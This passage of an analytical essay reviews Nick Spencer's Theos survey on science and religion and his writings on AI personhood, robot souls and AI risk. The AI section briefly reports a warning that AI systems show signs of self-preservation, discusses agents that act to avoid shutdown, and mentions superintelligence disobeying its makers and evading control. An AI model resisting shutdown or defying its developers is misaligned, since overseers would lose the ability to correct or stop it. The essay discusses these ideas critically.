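While writing the history, Spencer also ran a three-year project on science and religion today with Hannah Waite, a colleague at Theos, and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge. The Templeton Religion Trust funded it. They interviewed 101 experts between the autumn of 2019 and the autumn of 2020, usually for about an hour each. YouGov then surveyed 5,153 UK adults between 5 May and 13 June 2021. Spencer and Waite (2022) published the first results in *‘Science and Religion’*, and their book *The Landscapes of Science and Religion* followed in 2025.

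The share of the public who agreed with comparing faith to smallpox had fallen from 42 per cent to 20 since Theos opened. Even so, 57 per cent placed science and religion on the incompatible side of a ten-point scale, and 30 per cent on the compatible side. People were much less sure that there was a problem when asked about particular sciences.

| Does it make it hard to be religious? | Agree | Disagree |
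|---|---|---|
| The Big Bang theory | 39% | 31% |
| Astronomy and cosmology | 36% | 36% |
| Medical science | 32% | 40% |
| Neuroscience | 28% | 39% |
| Chemistry | 28% | 37% |
| Geology | 28% | 35% |
| Psychology | 25% | 40% |
| Climate science | 24% | 44% |

Spencer and Waite conclude that this is a conflict of image more than substance. They may be right, but the two sets of questions differ. Those about particular sciences let people say they neither agreed nor disagreed. The ten-point scale had no midpoint, and Spencer and Waite counted a score of five as incompatible, although many people who choose five probably mean "halfway". The 57 per cent is therefore likely to be too high. This problem doesn't affect the gap at the extremes, where 22 per cent thought science and religion strongly incompatible and 7 per cent thought them strongly compatible.

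Seventy-four per cent agreed that there is strong, reliable evidence for evolution, and 6 per cent disagreed. Ten per cent thought that God created the universe, the earth and all life within the past 10,000 years, compared with a third who had accepted much the same idea in 2008. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in thirteen years, so some of the change probably comes from how the pollsters asked. Among people who attend a service at least monthly, 21 per cent disagreed that the evidence for evolution is strong, compared with 3 per cent of the non-religious. These figures contradict Spencer and Waite's summary, in which they describe regular worshippers as only marginally more hostile to evolution than the non-religious.

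The experts included the physicist Brian Cox, the philosopher A. C. Grayling and the astronomer Martin Rees. Spencer and Waite chose them for their professional knowledge and sought a non-religious majority because they wanted to find the points of tension. Of the experts, 63 per cent were not religious and 55 per cent did not believe in God, but 64 per cent thought science and religion were compatible, about twice the share among the public.

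Spencer and Waite warn that the sample is in no sense statistically reliable, but they still infer that thinking more deeply makes people slightly more inclined to see science and religion as compatible. Selection could produce the same result, since the interviewees include theologians and several scholars of science and religion, and all of them were willing to give an hour to a Christian think tank. A hundred long interviews can reveal what kinds of disagreement exist and whether one complaint hides another, but not how common each kind is or whether a member of the public who ticks "incompatible" has any of them in mind. The survey could help with that, but New Humanist's *What do people believe about science and religion?* notes that the book uses it mainly to add context to the experts' views.

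The book uses the interviews to "disaggregate" science and religion, or break each into parts. Spencer and Waite borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that members of a family look alike without all sharing any one feature. Jordan (2025), in *Book review*, lists six features of science: its methods, subject, presuppositions, objectives, values and institutions. Religion has five: transcendence, belief, commitment, the formalising of belief in doctrine, and the formalising of commitment in rituals, laws and offices. An activity is more fully scientific or religious the more of these features it has, and two activities may both count as science without having the same four out of six.

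This avoids hopeless arguments over whether, say, a form of Buddhism without a creator is a religion, but it also blurs the boundary of what counts as one. The football team in Alan's comparison, from Spencer's 2004 article, would count as slightly religious because it demands commitment and has rituals. Spencer and Waite can accept that because they care more about locating disagreements than about where the boundary lies.

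They find four areas of disagreement:

- Metaphysics concerns what exists, and whether nature is all there is. *New Humanist* shared the authors' surprise at how often panpsychism came up, the belief that all matter has some consciousness.
- Method concerns how people come to know things, and whether science is the only reliable way.
- The human being is the area familiar from *Magisteria*. The survey gives a hint of it: 14 per cent of regular worshippers thought the risks of stem cell research outweigh its benefits, against 7 per cent of everyone, while on nuclear power they hardly differed from the rest.
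- Public authority and reasoning concerns who gets a say over science and its uses, and what sort of reasons they may give. One interviewee thought a religious body might well say sensible things that outsiders could accept, but not on the ground that God forbids something. Spencer had dealt with the same objection in *Doing God*.

Separating these areas helps because people can agree in one and disagree in another. An atheist and a bishop may disagree about whether God exists but want the same limits on embryo research, and they may still disagree about whether a bishop should have a vote on those limits.

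Jordan, who directs research at an Oxford centre for science and religion, welcomes the approach but says experts have been analysing all four areas for years, if not decades. That is fair, and two of the four are also the two questions of *Magisteria*. The interviews don't independently confirm the history, because Spencer worked on both and he and Waite categorised the transcripts themselves. The two additions, metaphysics and method, are more interesting. They cover Wootton's dispute about miracles, so the later book has a place for a conflict that was hard to place in the earlier one.

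*New Humanist* calls the book intelligent and important, but too polite. Its reviewer wanted more about bad faith and intellectual dishonesty, and was tired of believers crying "straw man" whenever a critic describes a traditional belief, since plenty of people do hold such beliefs. The survey partly supports that last point. Only 3 per cent of the British public take the Bible literally, word for word, but 21 per cent of people who go to church at least fortnightly do. Another 3 per cent of the public take the Qur'an that way, but 60 per cent of the Muslims in the sample do.

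## Artificial intelligence and what makes a person

In June 2018 IBM staged a debate in San Francisco between two human debaters and Project Debater, a program that can argue a case aloud. They debated subsidies for space exploration and wider use of telemedicine, and neither side knew the motions beforehand. An audience of IBM staff thought the machine had won, while the *Guardian* called the debate a draw. Spencer (2018), in a blog post for Theos that month, admitted that the machine would probably beat him too, but argued that winning would not make it a person, meaning someone with a claim to dignity and rights.

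### The posts of 2018

His argument has four premises:

1. Skill in argument does not separate people from machines.
2. A person's thoughts belong to someone who has a position in the world.
3. Having such a position depends on having a body with something at stake.
4. Project Debater has no such body, and only combines other people's positions.

Many defenders of human uniqueness would reject the first premise. They have claimed that machines could not master chess, then Go, then language, and have had to give up each claim. A common remaining argument is that a machine isn't really intelligent because it only gives back what people put in. Spencer thought he did the same. Nearly everything he might say in a debate came from books, articles and conversations, and he saw no difference in kind between his way of sorting it and the machine's.

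Spencer did see a difference in ownership. His arguments might be full of holes, but they were his because they came from his own place in the world. He drew on Immanuel Kant to answer the possible objection that a machine like Project Debater is better off without such a place because that makes it objective. Kant held that people know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. All knowledge is therefore somebody's. A machine that draws statistically on many human sources blends other people's viewpoints but has none of its own. It may judge better than many people do, but it remains "a very clever means" and not an end in itself.

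Spencer traced the difference to the body, through which people are materially invested in the world and so begin to know it. He wrote that Project Debater was not invested in this way "yet". He did not think a machine person was impossible in principle, but he thought IBM would first have to design something as fallible, prejudiced and subjective as the average human being.

Taken literally, that condition is too easy to meet, because a program can be wrong and prejudiced without being a person. Spencer tightened it in *AI and MRS GREN*, a post from October 2018. His children had told him that a machine would be alive if it passed MRS GREN, the school biology list of movement, respiration, sensitivity, growth, reproduction, excretion and nutrition. Computers loosely meet some of these criteria, since they can move, respond to their surroundings, give off heat as a kind of waste and take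 in power through a cable. But Spencer knew of none that respired, grew, reproduced or worked to find its own food. Living things hunt, earn wages, look for mates and care for their young, and so are invested in the world, whereas computers are only present in it. He concluded that people should treat machines as persons once they are "as vulnerably invested in our shared, temporal creation as we are".

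### Objections to the argument

Spencer's reviewers have written about his books and not about these posts, so the objections here are not theirs.

MRS GREN is a test for life, and life is at most one of the things a person needs. A bacterium passes because it feeds, grows and divides, but nobody thinks it is a person. Some people also fail items on the list. A patient on a ventilator, fed through a tube, does nothing to find food and may never have children, but is plainly a person. Spencer's closing phrase handles both cases better. The patient is about as vulnerable as anyone can be and shares a world with other people, while the bacterium is vulnerable, since it can die, but shares very little with anybody. However, the phrase depends mostly on the words "as we are", and Spencer does not say which parts of human vulnerability matter.

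The two posts are also hard to reconcile on borrowed ideas. In June Spencer granted that people assemble their arguments from other people's, much as the machine does. In October he wrote that if a computer thinks, "it thinks others' thoughts after them". Borrowing can't disqualify the computer if it doesn't disqualify him, and a machine that proves a new theorem isn't repeating anyone's thought. Spencer could reply that borrowed ideas become his when he takes them up from his own position, with his own interests at stake. That is a good reply, but it makes the point about borrowing redundant, because the whole argument then depends on having a stake.

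Project Debater had nothing to lose once the debate was over. It is harder to say whether an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal on its own over many steps, has anything to lose. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a speaker in the House of Lords in January 2026 cited a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, that AI systems show "signs of self-preservation". A system that acts to avoid shutdown behaves as if it had something at stake, but it may do so only because it can't finish its task once it is off. In that case, shutdown is bad for the task but not necessarily for the agent. Operators can also copy an agent or restore it from a backup, so its losses are less final than a person's.

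However, an agent that had no backup and had to earn money to pay for its own electricity would come uncomfortably close to Spencer's examples of hunting for food and going out to work. Anyone who still denied that it had a stake would probably say that nothing matters to it because it feels nothing. That is a claim about consciousness, which Spencer left out of both posts.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a materialist, offers one way to fill the gap. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) presents his prize-winning essay as a rigorous challenge to the idea that complex computation can produce consciousness. If Seth is right that only living things are conscious, then Spencer's children had a point, because a creature would have to be alive for anything to matter to it. Michael Reiss, a professor of science education, asks what would have to be true for robots *never* to become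 persons. On Spencer's view, it would have to be impossible to build a machine with the right kind of stake, and he has never claimed that it is.

Spencer also wrote that the question would stay open even if a descendant of Project Debater won a prize at the Oxford Union. AI has since become good at changing people's minds. This doesn't weaken Spencer's argument, because he had already allowed for it, but it makes one consequence of his view more pressing. If he is right, a machine that persuades someone uses arguments that nobody holds, and it loses nothing if the cause is bad. Spencer accepted that people might defer to a machine's skill in argument, but he did not ask how far they should.

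### Robots and souls

Spencer returned to the subject in *Spiritual Silicon*, a briefing paper on whether robots could one day have souls, from his project with Waite on science and religion (Waite and Spencer, 2022). In the YouGov survey for the project, 5 per cent of UK adults thought robots would one day have souls and 75 per cent disagreed. Seventeen per cent agreed that people will one day have to extend human rights to robots, and 56 per cent disagreed. Among the under-30s, 27 per cent agreed. YouGov asked these questions in 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion now.

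The 75 per cent is also less of a consensus than it looks. Pepinster reports in *Yes, the machines are starting to think for themselves*, her account of a briefing on the paper, that the people most opposed to the idea of robot souls were those who clearly rejected human spirituality or immortality, closely followed by those who clearly believed in it. Presumably the first group thinks that nobody has a soul, and the second that only humans do. Prayer made little difference. Among those who prayed often, 80 per cent disagreed, as did 74 per cent of those who never prayed. In Theos' *Men are twice as likely as women to consider an AI companion* (2022), Spencer said that people tend to assume religion decides such answers, when other factors, "not least gender", play a massive role.

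At the briefing Spencer again named the body as the key difference between people and robots, and added two arguments he had not used in 2018. The first was that people have made terrible mistakes about who counts as a person, such as racist attitudes to black people, so present certainties deserve some suspicion. The second was that if intelligence or processing power made someone a person, many people with profound disabilities, or with injuries from an accident, would not qualify. The second is a strong argument against any test based on ability, but a defender of machine rights could use the first against Spencer.

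A month later a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published a conversation with it and hired a lawyer for it, and Google put him on paid leave. Spencer (2022), in *Is there anybody in there?*, found the transcript obviously imitative. When asked what gave it joy, LaMDA said it liked spending time with friends and family. Spencer wrote that if this was a person, it was one raised on dictionary definitions and bad how-to guides.

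He nevertheless drew on Lemoine's statement that he had judged LaMDA's personhood by trying to get to know it. Spencer distinguishes two ways of knowing. Scientists keep themselves out of what they study, which works well for things. People come to know persons by committing themselves to them, as friendship and marriage require. He concluded that people would need conversation as well as laboratory work to recognise a new kind of person.

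This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 posts. Engineers train language models on human conversation, so a model will seem most like a person in conversation, whether or not it has a stake in anything. Readers can tell that LaMDA's answer about friends and family is hollow only because they already know that LaMDA has no family. A better model would avoid that slip, and the person talking to it would then learn less from the conversation.

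Spencer also objects to believers' quick appeals to the soul. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to theology?* (2023), an extract from *Magisteria*, describes religious people who welcomed robots up to a point but insisted that AI could not have a soul. He finds their reasoning circular, since they hold that robots have no souls because only humans can have them. The criticism is fair against anyone who offers no other account of the soul. But Thomas Aquinas, following Aristotle, took the soul to be what makes a living body alive. On that account, a robot lacks a soul because it isn't alive. This argument isn't circular, and it is close to the MRS GREN criteria for life.

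Eve Poole, who also spoke at the briefing, is more hopeful about machines. When another speaker said that no computer had ever felt amazement, she replied, "We don't know that!" In *Robot Souls*, Poole argues that engineers have kept emotion, intuition, error and the search for meaning out of AI because these looked like "junk code". She thinks this code makes people human and keeps them helping one another, and that programmers should reconsider leaving it out. Spencer interviewed her about the book for Reading Our Times in *When will AI evolve a soul?* (2024). Her proposal is close to his first condition for a machine person, that it should be as fallible and subjective as a human being. It would not meet his second, because a program with emotions and intuitions would still lack a body of its own, which he now thought essential.

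### *Playing God*

That interview belonged to a podcast series built around Spencer's book with Hannah Waite, *Playing God* (2024). Spencer and Waite think humans play God whether they like it or not and have a responsibility to do it well, although the phrase is usually a reproach to scientists who interfere with life. For them the issue is "what kind of god we should seek to imitate" (quoted in McKee 2024, *Nick Spencer and Hannah Waite*). Their answer is the God whom Christians see in the self-giving love of Jesus, so they judge what people do with technology by whether it shows a willingness to sacrifice for the good of others.

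This rules out a bad argument, since the old objection would count against vaccines as much as against gene editing. The new test is better for judging motives than risks, because an engineer may work selflessly for other people's good and still build something dangerous.

One of the book's eight chapters covers AI, and the others cover immortality, alien life, vaccination, the personhood of animals, mental health, abortion and gene editing. Smart's *Should humans embrace the challenge of “playing God”?* gives the fullest account of the AI chapter. Spencer and Waite describe two camps. One expects AI to surpass humans in intelligence, by which it means processing information. The other says that AI can never be human because it has no soul. They think both camps go wrong by disregarding the body. Humans are fragile, short-lived bodies who live in relationships and depend on one another, and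 all of this shapes how they see the world and their place in it.

The relationships are the main addition since the 2018 posts, where the stake was largely survival. They help distinguish a person from a bacterium, which has a stake but no relationships of this kind. The chapter on immortality makes a similar point against transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Some transhumanists hope to upload their minds to a computer, whereas Christians hope for the resurrection of the body in a community of people whom God has changed. Spencer and Waite suggest that endless life without such a change might be a "dismal and terrifying prospect".

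The chapter on animals is harder to reconcile with the one on AI. Spencer and Waite consider whether clever and sympathetic animals should count as persons. They argue that abilities such as intelligence and empathy are the wrong basis for personhood, and point instead to language, which opens up a shared world of meaning, moral obligation and love. In their view, persons emerge from the relationships that this world makes possible. They exclude the elephant, which has a vulnerable body and a social life, because it lacks language in this sense, but they exclude the chatbot, which has language or something very like it, because it lacks a vulnerable body. A critic could suspect them of picking whichever test gives the answer they want.

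Spencer and Waite's best defence is that personhood needs both, because the relationships they have in mind are between creatures who can talk to each other and can also be hurt. This position is coherent, but it has to account for people who never acquire language. Spencer and Waite may be able to do that, because they hold that a person is someone whom others speak to, attend to and love into existence, which is true of a baby long before it can answer. But people now speak to and attend to chatbots too, and some say they love them.

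None of the reviewers raises this problem. Ward, writing again in *Church Times*, says that the AI chapter considers whether artificial intelligences can ever be conscious and, if so, how people should treat them. He approves of the book's general conclusion that humans are embodied, social, responsible and fragile. He also agrees that their dignity rests on more than intelligence, since love gives their lives a purpose. McKee, who has a background in genetics, says little about AI. He praises Spencer and Waite for asking the right questions without pressing a particular theological position, and quotes their remark that single answers to what a human is "are almost always inadequate". All three reviewers write from Christian circles, and a secular philosopher of mind would probably have questioned more closely why a body matters.

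### Danger, prophecy and policy

Spencer has written less about what AI might do to people than about what AI is. His strongest warning came in *Humanism matters in the age of AI*, a 2021 essay for Engelsberg Ideas. He argues that humanism was religious long before it was anti-religious. Renaissance humanists were mostly sincere Christians, and in 1936 Jacques Maritain, one of the four thinkers in Spencer's thesis, defended an "integral" humanism against ideologies that reduced people to isolated individuals or absorbed them into the collective. Spencer wanted religious and secular humanists to make peace because both are committed to human dignity, rights and freedom, and he thought that commitment was in danger. He considered the threat from populists and authoritarian regimes trivial compared with the threat from genetic engineering and AI.

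That is a very large claim, and he supports it with little more than Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* and a remark by Martin Rees, who had told him on Reading Our Times that humanity's artificial descendants might have only "an algorithmic understanding" of human emotions. Spencer worries less about machines killing people than about people ceasing to believe that being human matters once they can edit or remake themselves. Authoritarian governments were already denying people their rights when he wrote, so the ranking needs more argument than he gives it.

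By 2023 Spencer was treating the grander predictions about AI as a kind of religion. In the *Magisteria* extract, he starts from Thomas Hobbes, who thought the body was a machine and reasoning a form of computation, which implies that people could in theory build a human being. Modern followers of this idea expect a "Singularity", the point at which AI improves itself so fast that it leaves humans behind. Spencer compares their hopes with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, which combines alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live in it. Futurists who expect to upload their minds and spread across the cosmos share all three features.

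The comparison works well for those hopes, but less well for Stephen Hawking's warning, which Spencer also quotes, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking did not promise a transformed life in a better world. A forecast can also resemble an apocalypse and still be right, so the resemblance doesn't help us judge how probable the forecast is.

In January 2025, Spencer (2025) wrote in *Rebellious Creation* that he would not welcome a superintelligent and perhaps malign AI, and did not think it likely. Baroness Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive, had said on Radio 4 that a superintelligent model might decide to do something other than what its makers had programmed. Spencer saw a parallel with the story of Eden, in which a maker of a different order creates something good and gives it commands, and the creature grows confident in its own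 wisdom and disobeys.

He gave no reasons for thinking so, and his work on personhood doesn't supply any. In 2018 he had accepted that machines could out-think people, but denied that they had a point of view of their own. A machine can do great harm without one if it pursues a badly chosen goal with enough skill. The speaker in the Lords debate a year later was worried about this kind of capability. Parallel Parliament records the claim that many experts expect superintelligence within five to ten years, and that nobody has a method for controlling it. The danger would be the same whether or not such a system was a person, though its personhood would matter a good deal to anyone deciding whether it would be right to switch it off.

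Spencer began the 2025 post by setting aside the British government's plans for AI. He does not appear to have since published a view on catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in development.
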